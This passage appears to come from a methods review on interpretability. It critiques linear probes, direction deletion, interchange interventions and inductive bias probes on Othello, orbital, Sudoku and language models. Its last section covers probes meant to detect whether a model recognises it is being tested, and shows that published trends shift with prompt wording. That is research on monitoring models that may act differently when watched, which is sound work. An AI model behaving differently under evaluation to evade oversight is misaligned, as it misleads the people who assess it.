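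The derivation shows that least squares is prone to this failure, but it doesn't show that ridge regression finds the directions a model uses. The evidence for ridge is that its directions came close to those of DAS on two models, even though the researchers used the effects of interventions only to choose the ridge penalty. They recommend choosing the penalty this way. However, the theory covers only regression, and most probes are classifiers.

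### Information that survives deletion

Many studies skip the repeated deletions of amnesic probing and delete only the probe's own direction. They conclude that the model needed the information if performance drops and didn't need it otherwise. *Refit the Probe* trains a new probe on the altered activations to check whether the deletion removed the information. For a transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, probe accuracy was 100 percent before and after the deletion. On parity, probe accuracy for Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state, was 98.7 percent before and 98.8 percent after.

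Suppose an activation stores the same bit twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the bit perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the deletion makes the model fail even though the activation still contains the bit. If they use the second copy, the deletion has no effect even though the model depends entirely on the bit.

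To remove the information more thoroughly, the study deleted directions until new probes failed or it had deleted 100 of the layer's 128 directions. It measured the effect on parity and on a task that involves keeping track of the order of three objects. Deleting a single direction removed at most 5 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed between 78 and 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4 percent. Single deletions alone would have suggested that these models hardly used the information the probes read.

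In one training run of the tenth combination, Mamba on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51 percent, yet the model performed as well as before. This is the result to expect when a model doesn't need the linearly readable form of a property at the layer where the directions were deleted. In larger pretrained models, however, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, even after 256 deletions.

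*Refit the Probe* argues that even a large drop in accuracy after a single deletion doesn't show that the model needed the information. On the bracket task, accuracy fell by close to a third after one deletion, while a new probe lost no accuracy. The argument is correct, but a large drop can still be evidence that the model uses the information. In the study's controls, deleting random directions with about the same variance did almost no damage, so the model does seem to rely on the deleted direction, even if it could have used another copy of the information equally well.

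The layer where a probe reads a property best may not be the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, but deleting the direction reduced task accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. Swapping activations can also give a different result from deleting directions. Near the end of a pretrained Mamba, swapping in the whole activation restored 97.5 percent of the difference in the model's score for the correct parity, although deleting any one direction there had almost no effect.

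### Pathways that are normally idle

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the model on the input 1, but replace the units' component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value for the input 5. The units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the third unit's value.

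The direction combines two unrelated units, one that differs between the inputs but has no route to the output, and another that has a route to the output but never varies. Swapping along this direction uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second. DAS might well find such a direction, because it selects directions only by whether the swap has the right effect.

They found this in GPT-2 as well. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each position separately) contributes little to it. Yet they used DAS to find a direction inside that MLP, and swapping it reduced the model's preference for the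 right name by 46.7 percent. Swapping the MLP's whole activation increased the preference by 8 percent.

In GPT-2, an MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the directions have no effect on what follows. A direction can therefore be tested by removing the part of it that cannot affect the output. A genuine effect should remain, but the effect of the MLP direction fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. For a direction in the activation that all later layers read, the effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent, where anything above 100 means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

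In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the examples in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the first objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, one can rotate its hidden units so that the "illusory" direction carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model, so the comparison with swapping the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. If swapping part of a component has an effect but swapping all of it has none, the partial swap has probably created a combination of values that the model never produces by itself.

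### Alignments with random networks

DAS uses rotations, but any reversible function could replace them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in that general form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the function is unrestricted, the method can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for its task.

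The theorem has five conditions: there are countably many possible inputs, different inputs give different activations at every layer, every output is reachable from every layer, the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and the network solves the task. The second condition also underlies the data-processing argument about probes. If an activation identifies the input, a flexible enough function can calculate the algorithm's variables from it and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the function can map the new combination of coordinates to an activation that produces the required answer. The function can therefore compute the algorithm itself, while the network only has to encode the input and convert the resulting activation into an output.

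The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the network, but trained functions came surprisingly close. On the four-object task, Sutter and colleagues' functions scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on the task with the two names. In the largest model, an eight-layer alignment function scored nearly perfectly on new examples before training and at every stage of it, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model.

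Greater flexibility can also make a finding disappear. With rotations, the variables of the four-object task were easy to find in the first layer and hard in the third, as in the original DAS study, but with flexible functions they were about equally easy to find in every layer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the debate over how complex a probe should be, and see no principled way to settle either. Allowing only rotations avoids the problem only if we have some other reason to think that the model stores its variables along straight directions.

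Rotations can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks and found that it could not raise the score for small ones, but could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large random network contains many accidental mechanisms, and a search may find one that works, so an intervention needs an untrained-network control for the same reason that a probe does.

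### From use to structure

An intervention that passes these checks supports the claim that the output depends on a particular part of the activation in the way the variable predicts, which no probe score can do. It is more convincing if the edit also changes outputs that were not used to choose the direction. For example, when Mohammadpour and Franke pushed along one direction, the forecasts for two variables moved together by the amounts that Bayes' rule requires.

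Even so, an intervention can't identify the process that produced the data. Suppose that raising the model's belief in setting A of the two-setting machine changes its forecast exactly as it should. We would expect the same change if the data came from the machine that splits A into the copies A1 and A2.

Swaps cannot show whether a direction represents the machine being in A1 or A2. The two copies have the same future, so swapping one for the other should leave the forecast unchanged, and any direction that the network ignores passes that test. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect interchange score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. A network that does not distinguish the copies could therefore get a perfect score for a three-state algorithm. Swaps can test a variable only if changing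 it should change the output, and they can distinguish two candidate structures only where the structures predict different outputs.

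## Whether the model applies the supposed structure to new problems

Two structures that agree on one task can imply different answers on another. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws give nearly the same positions for the planets, but only Newton's laws give the force between a planet and the Sun. Whether a model has captured the rules behind its data can therefore also be tested by giving it a few examples of a new task that depends on those rules and checking whether its answers to the remaining cases follow them.

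### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a method called the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, the method fine-tunes the model (continues training its weights on new data) rather than reading its activations.

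One of their examples is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each symbol moves it left or right or leaves it in place. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The procedure starts with a network trained to predict the next symbol.

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each labelled according to its state.
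3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

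R-IB is high if sequences that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different predictions. A network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For states that vary continuously, they compare the network with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state.

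They prefer this to an ordinary probe partly because a probe can't show which of several decodable descriptions of the state the model relies on. A probe's score also depends on how the experimenter writes the state down, whereas R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs share a state. But like a probe, the method can only test a structure the experimenter has already thought of.

### Planets without Newton

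Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of a sun and up to ten planets, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it on small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the state in Newtonian mechanics. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. When they fine-tuned it on 1 percent of the force vectors along the orbits of our solar system, it also predicted the rest badly.

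In a larger experiment, the model learned to predict the strength of the force, which Newton's law gives as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't include the distance $r$. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of an oracle, which predicted each force from the two labelled examples with the most similar states.

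The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair. The Sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The force depends on the mass, yet even a perfect physicist could not work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues provided two forces from each test orbit during fine-tuning, which is enough to determine the missing factor, but the transformer had to absorb this information into its weights, while the oracle received the masses directly.

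This objection doesn't explain all the failures. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces along each orbit so that the masses made no difference. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. Symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, in which force falls exponentially with distance.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the model's design. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values had its own randomly initialised embedding, so the model had to learn from data which values were neighbours. A linear probe on the published model's embeddings recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a poor map can't work out distances, let alone forces. But this model predicted positions almost perfectly,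 so it must have distinguished nearby values. Liu and colleagues concede that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

They made three changes:

- The model received and predicted coordinates as continuous numbers, so it no longer had to learn which values were close together.
- During training, they added random noise to the past positions. Without it, small errors accumulated when the model continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away.
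- They varied how many past positions the model could use. Under Newton's laws two are enough, because together they give the planet's position and velocity.

They also simplified the data to one planet per orbit, with the same gravitational strength throughout. The table shows the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes on the best layer for two kinds of quantity.

| Quantity | Model using 2 positions | Model using 100 positions |
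|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model with a short memory becomes Newtonian, meaning that it calculates forces. They conclude that a model with a long memory becomes Keplerian, meaning that it fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues it. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, so better prediction did not bring the model closer to Newton's description.

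The probe scores show only which description, the force or the ellipse, is easier to read out linearly. Both models have the information for both descriptions. When gravitational strength is constant, the force is a function of the planet's current position, which both models receive as input, and two positions a known time apart essentially determine the ellipse. A random nonlinear layer might already make the force fairly easy to read from the position, so an untrained-network control would be especially useful. Liu and colleagues list their reliance on linear probes as a limitation. A probe score of 0.999 for force doesn't show that the model would extrapolate by Newton's law after seeing a few forces, which is what the original model failed to do.

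### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips every line of the opponent's discs enclosed between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that receives only the list of moves and learns to predict legal next moves in games made up of random legal moves. The latent variable is the state of the board, which the moves determine completely, so the Bayes ceiling for predicting it is 100 percent.

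*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this experiment and used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes with a hidden layer succeeded, but linear probes did much worse. An intervention then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe predicted a different board. The network switched to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have reached that board.

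Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. A linear probe can read these labels far more accurately than the discs' colours. To get a disc's colour from its label, a probe has to compare whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer, in percent.

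| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0 |
| Most common state of the square at that point in a game, without a network | 61.8 |
| Linear probe, black or white | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe, black or white | 98.7 |
| Linear probe, own or opponent's | 99.6 |

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention. They added the probe's direction for "own" or "opponent's" to the activations at every layer and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, about the same as the original method's 0.12.

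The untrained network is a poor control here because its probe did worse than a guess that ignores the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses a more demanding input baseline, which predicts the state of each square from where each player has moved and how long ago, without working out any flips. This baseline was right about 80 percent of the time. Garg's linear probe for black or white scored 74 percent, which is possible without any information about flips. The linear probe for own or opponent's discs scored 98.6 percent, closing 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This is strong evidence that the activations carry the results of flips, at least for a network that plays legal moves almost without error.

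The finding extends to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### New tasks on the Othello board

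Vafa and colleagues applied their method to five kinds of network trained on Othello, all of which predicted legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. They gave boards random labels and used openings of up to ten moves, chosen so that a network couldn't succeed just by detecting that two sequences contained the same moves in a different order. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs. The table compares each trained network with one that started the fine-tuning from random weights.

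| Network | R-IB, untrained / trained | D-IB, untrained / trained | Accuracy on which colour leads (%), untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 | 75.5 / 79.2 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with gates) | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 | 78.6 / 90.1 |
| Transformer | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 | 75.4 / 95.6 |
| Mamba | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 | 81.6 / 93.7 |
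| Mamba-2 | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 | 82.1 / 97.0 |

Training made four of the five networks more likely to treat identical boards alike, but made all five less likely to tell different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks were especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for these pairs and 0.625 for other pairs. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. They suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to find the next legal moves, which is all that their training task directly rewards.

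However, a low D-IB doesn't necessarily mean that a network doesn't represent the board. Suppose a network represents all 64 squares perfectly and then has to learn random labels for 100 boards. It might well rely on a few squares that happen to predict the labels, and so give the same answer for any two boards that match on those squares. This would lower its D-IB, even though it extrapolated only from the board. A low R-IB is harder to explain this way, because identical boards match on every square.

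The last column of the table shows that training improved the transformer's accuracy by 20 points, although neither of its inductive bias scores improved. Vafa and colleagues report that the ratio of R-IB to $1-\text{D-IB}$ correlates with accuracy on three tasks of this kind, with coefficients of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better. But they omit the signs of the coefficients, which are all negative when calculated from the published scores, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained recurrent network, which has a ratio of about 23 and did poorly on all three tasks. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion, and the accuracy figures show that training on legal moves helped networks learn new facts about the board.

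### One procedure or many shortcuts

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of Othello-GPT: the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to find legal moves. Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 found that the first step looks quite unlike the rules of the game. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the error. Their best guess was that the network combines many such shortcuts.

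The architecture may be part of the reason. A person can update the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates in sequence. The second step also varies. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the right moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Even so, editing the board late in the game still changed the moves as it should, with 0.11 errors on average.

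Vafa and colleagues see the shortcuts as support for their own findings. But a network can reach the right board by using many local rules, and the probes and interventions show that Othello-GPT usually reaches the right board. The shortcuts matter for the claim of shared structure, which requires the same rules as well as the same latent variables. Othello-GPT has a usable representation of the board, but the evidence suggests that it lacks the general rule for flipping discs.

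### Sudoku

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions, and it solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. They then applied linear probes to its activations just after it had read all the clues.

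Probes for the digit in a particular cell were right at most 80 percent of the time, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Probes for which digits a cell could still take were also perfect there, so the lower accuracy was not simply due to probing individual cells. A digit is possible in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a weighted sum of those three facts is enough to determine whether the digit is possible.

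The directions of the probes fit this explanation. If each probe for a possible digit were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box, then the probes for two cells that share $k$ of these groups would have a cosine similarity of $k/3$. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 for cells that share one group and 0.65 for cells that share two.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a linear probe on a plain list of the clues could also tell perfectly whether a digit was in a row. A digit can occur only once in a row, so the probe would just add up nine entries. A probe on the same list could also identify the digit in any filled cell, which makes the network's 80 percent on that task the surprising result. It suggests that the network has partly discarded the individual cells, or stored them nonlinearly, and kept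 the information needed to apply the rules.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also intervened by editing the three relevant directions so that the correct next digit seemed to be already in the cell's row, column and box. The edit changed the network's first choice in more than 99 percent of cases at layer 4. But a similar edit at the earliest layer changed it in 98.7 percent of cases, even though they say the representation forms only at layer 4. Their more selective interventions are better evidence. Disabling a part of the network that attends to the three middle columns made illegal digits more likely there and slightly less likely elsewhere. They also found 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit is left for a particular cell. Disabling the neurons for one such cell lowered the probability of the right digit by 0.59 and didn't harm the prediction for another such cell on the same board.

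These experiments show that parts of the network apply Sudoku's constraints to new puzzles. They don't test whether the network could use the constraints for a different task, such as judging whether a finished grid contains a mistake.

### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

A network might represent the rules and still fail the inductive bias probe because fine-tuning doesn't use that representation. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The inputs identified cities by code numbers and didn't include their coordinates, but a linear probe could recover a map of the world from the network's activations.

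Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one task that included them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a considerable extent, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone. A probe trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning had included distances. A network trained on the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem.

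The same network, with the same map, therefore passed or failed depending on the task used for fine-tuning. Park concludes that a network can have a well-organised representation when it makes predictions, but gradient descent may bypass it when changing the weights. The experiment used small models and doesn't explain why fine-tuning on distances is harmful. It also added new cities to a known set of tasks, whereas Vafa and colleagues added new tasks to a known world, so it shows only that their negative results could have this cause.

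The small amount of fine-tuning data is another reason for caution. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 examples, while Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for the Othello board needed about 100,000 to converge. Even if a probe can read the board from a network almost perfectly, 100 labels could be too few for the network to learn which part of the board is relevant. The results also depend a good deal on the number of examples. When Vafa and colleagues increased it from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

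Vafa and colleagues could answer that the cause makes no difference. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, including the way it adapts to new data, and a model that can't apply its knowledge to a new task is of little use there, whatever its activations contain. They also saw failures without fine-tuning. In 2025, they prompted the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a planet's positions and a few force values, and most of the predictions for the other forces were poor. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and nobody had trained these models specifically on orbits.

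The test is therefore more informative when a model passes than when it fails, as long as a network with random weights fails after the same fine-tuning. This comparison is needed because the model might have learned the structure from the new examples.

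## Probes on language models when the true structure is unknown

Researchers who probe a network for the state of an Othello board can check every square against the rules of the game. Many probes on large language models target properties that have no such rules, such as whether a text is toxic or whether the model suspects it is being tested.

### What natural text takes away

Nobody can calculate the Bayes ceiling (the best possible accuracy) for a property of natural text without knowing the process that generated the text. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time might therefore be close to that ceiling or far below it.

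The labels are also less certain. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked two psychologists to rate how responsible and how blameworthy the characters in short stories were on a four-level scale. The psychologists agreed 86.8 percent of the time, and the researchers kept only the questions where they did. This gives cleaner labels but removes many of the hard cases. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, instead took labels from a language model, which sorted another model's stated reasons into five categories. A probe trained on such labels can learn the labelling model's tendencies, including its mistakes.

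Properties of natural text also tend to correlate with its topic, format or length. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used a separate network to break a model's activations into components called features, then traced a sentiment probe's output back to them. The most informative feature was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the kind of text rather than the sentiment.

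Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe on film reviews and tests it on 2,000 new ones, half of them positive. An exclamation mark appears in 950 of the positive reviews and 50 of the negative ones. A probe that detects only exclamation marks classifies 1,900 reviews correctly, or 95 percent. To discover that the probe relies on punctuation, the researcher has to look separately at the 100 reviews in which punctuation and sentiment disagree. Overall accuracy on new reviews doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same cue. A control with random labels doesn't reveal it either, because the probe scores 50 percent on those, which gives it a selectivity of 45 points.

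| What the probe reads | Accuracy on 1,900 usual reviews (%) | Accuracy on 100 exceptions (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks only | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Sentiment, with errors unrelated to punctuation | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Mostly exclamation marks | 99 | 39 | 96 |

The probe with the highest overall accuracy does worse than a coin toss on the exceptions.

### Word-frequency floors

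A researcher can check the exceptions only after thinking of the cue. A more general precaution is to train a classifier on the text alone and see how well it performs. The usual classifier uses counts of words and short phrases, with less weight on those that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the same answer. For probes that identify a text's author, *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines: short character sequences, words, 14 statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the input embeddings.

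These floors can be high. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require. A classifier using only word frequencies identified the level 73 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* shows how much the floor can affect a conclusion about training. Its probes on the language model OLMo-2 1B had to tell apart sentences that differ in a word or two. For the moral contrast, the sentences can differ in a single loaded word ("betrayed" versus "greeted") or in a milder word whose moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, as in lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the probes' scores averaged over layers.

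| Contrast | Word classifier | Probe after 36,000 training steps | First step at which the probe reached 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded or neutral word | 86 | 96.0 | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80 | 97.6 | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning set by context | 63 | 76.9 | 5,000 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 59 | 77.4 | 6,000 |

The properties became readable in exactly the order of the word classifier's scores. This order may only reflect how well a single word distinguishes the two sides of each contrast, rather than the model learning morality before grammar.

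To test whether the probes relied on single words, the study divided the context-dependent sentences into four types, such as those where a motive or a victim determines the moral meaning. It trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which had almost none of the same contrasting words. On the fully trained model, the probes were 84.8 percent accurate, compared with 59.8 percent for a word classifier. The study concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context.

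The test rules out a memorised list of words. But "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant, and a trained model probably places words of similar tone near each other. A probe could therefore transfer by detecting the tone of individual words, which a word classifier can't do for words it has never seen. A baseline built from the model's input embeddings would help show whether word tone explains the transfer.

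### Beating the best surface classifier

*Excess Separability* sets a stricter standard for probes that detect whether a model saw a test's questions during training. Such a probe has to tell suspect items from items the model can't have seen. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, the suspect texts are older than the others. A classifier with no access to the model separates them with about 85.5 percent accuracy, so a probe's success on WikiMIA is weak evidence of what the model remembers.

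The surface classifier in this study combines the average input embedding, short character sequences, statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. The excess separability at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\ell = A_\ell - A_{\text{surface}},$$

where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and $A_{\text{surface}}$ is the surface classifier's.

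This subtraction was unreliable. In simulations without any memorisation, enlarging the surface classifier's input from 96 to 1,200 features lowered its accuracy from 65.2 to 57.0 percent, because it had too few examples to learn so many weights. A test based on the largest excess at any layer should falsely detect memorisation 5 percent of the time. It did so 3 percent of the time with 96 features and 99 percent of the time with 1,200.

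The study therefore compares layers with each other. If the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, the surface classifier's accuracy cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\text{surface}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell.$$

Surface differences can become easier or harder to read in deeper layers, so the study makes a further correction. It splits the unseen items into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do, and trains probes to separate them. Memory cannot contribute to accuracy in this placebo comparison, so the study subtracts that accuracy from the original probes' accuracy at each layer.

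The best test of the method used a model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers had added a random selection of a benchmark's questions to its training data. The surface classifier scored between 50.8 and 51.5 percent, as expected with random selection. One of four probe tests gave a significant result ($p = 0.0075$), but it was for questions the model had seen 7 times, not 50. The placebo correction also varied considerably with how the items were split, and allowing for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

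The study found no evidence of memorisation that a linear probe could read, but it could have missed a weak signal. In simulations, the method usually detected differences of one to two points between layers. But the simulations underestimated how much the placebo varied, so the method is probably less sensitive on real text.

### Position in a chain of reasoning

Sometimes researchers know the most likely cue in advance and can design control labels to target it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's reasoning leads to the right answer. The most likely cue for these probes is the activation's position. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher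 than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Control probes, trained on labels shuffled within each position, reached only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the original scores. The one clear failure, not visible in the averages, was on questions about causal judgement, where Qwen's probe reached 0.52, just 0.04 above its control.

The shuffling also moves labels from one question to another, so it doesn't control for differences between questions. A probe that recognised easy questions would beat this control without detecting anything about the reasoning's progress. Shuffling labels only within each question would test whether a probe does this.

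A cue can also appear partway through the reasoning. Mendi and Bent's model decides whether to speak or stay silent in a conversation. Before the model started reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a word classifier applied to the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, a probe at the starting position reached 0.997, so a probe can detect a decision at that position if the model has already made one.

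Mendi and Bent infer that the reasoning model decides late. The low early scores support this, but the later score of 0.976 is harder to interpret because the model has written out its reasons by then. As Mendi and Bent note, the probe may just be detecting the conclusion in that text. The word classifier was given only the conversation, so a fair comparison at the end would also give it the written reasoning.

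### The wording that defines a direction

Text classifiers and control labels address the examples used to test a probe, but the examples that define its direction can matter just as much. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes said to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes without fitting a classifier. They average a model's activations over prompts that announce a test, subtract the average over prompts that describe ordinary use, and take the result as the direction. They then measure how well it separates other prompts. Two research groups had used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and they found opposite trends.

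Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, paired each test description with each ordinary-use description, and placed the same tasks after every description. Each of the 36 pairs gave one direction in each of four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

Across pairs, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Keeping the test description the same but changing the ordinary use from "an agent partway through a job" to "a private chat" moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Both published trends lie within the range Noël obtained by changing only the wording.

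With only four models, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely if the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size. But noise from the choice of test prompts does not fully explain the trends, because each pair of descriptions gave much the same trend when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the 400 prompts, with a reliability of 0.87. Six sizes of a newer model, Qwen3, also gave correlations from −0.62 to nearly 1.

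The directions also differed between pairs of descriptions. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël also estimated how reliably the scores rank models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + E}, \qquad E = \frac{W}{k} + \frac{P}{n} + \frac{R}{kn}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of wordings and $n$ the number of blocks of test prompts. $M$ is the variance between models and $E$ the error in comparing them. Within the error, $W$ and $P$ measure how much the differences between models change with the wording and with the test prompts, and $R$ is the remainder. Differences between models made up only 0.8 percent of the total variance. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited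 wordings would raise it to 0.541. These values come from four models in one family, and the reliability elsewhere reached 0.263. But in every family Noël tried, the wording mattered more than the test prompts.

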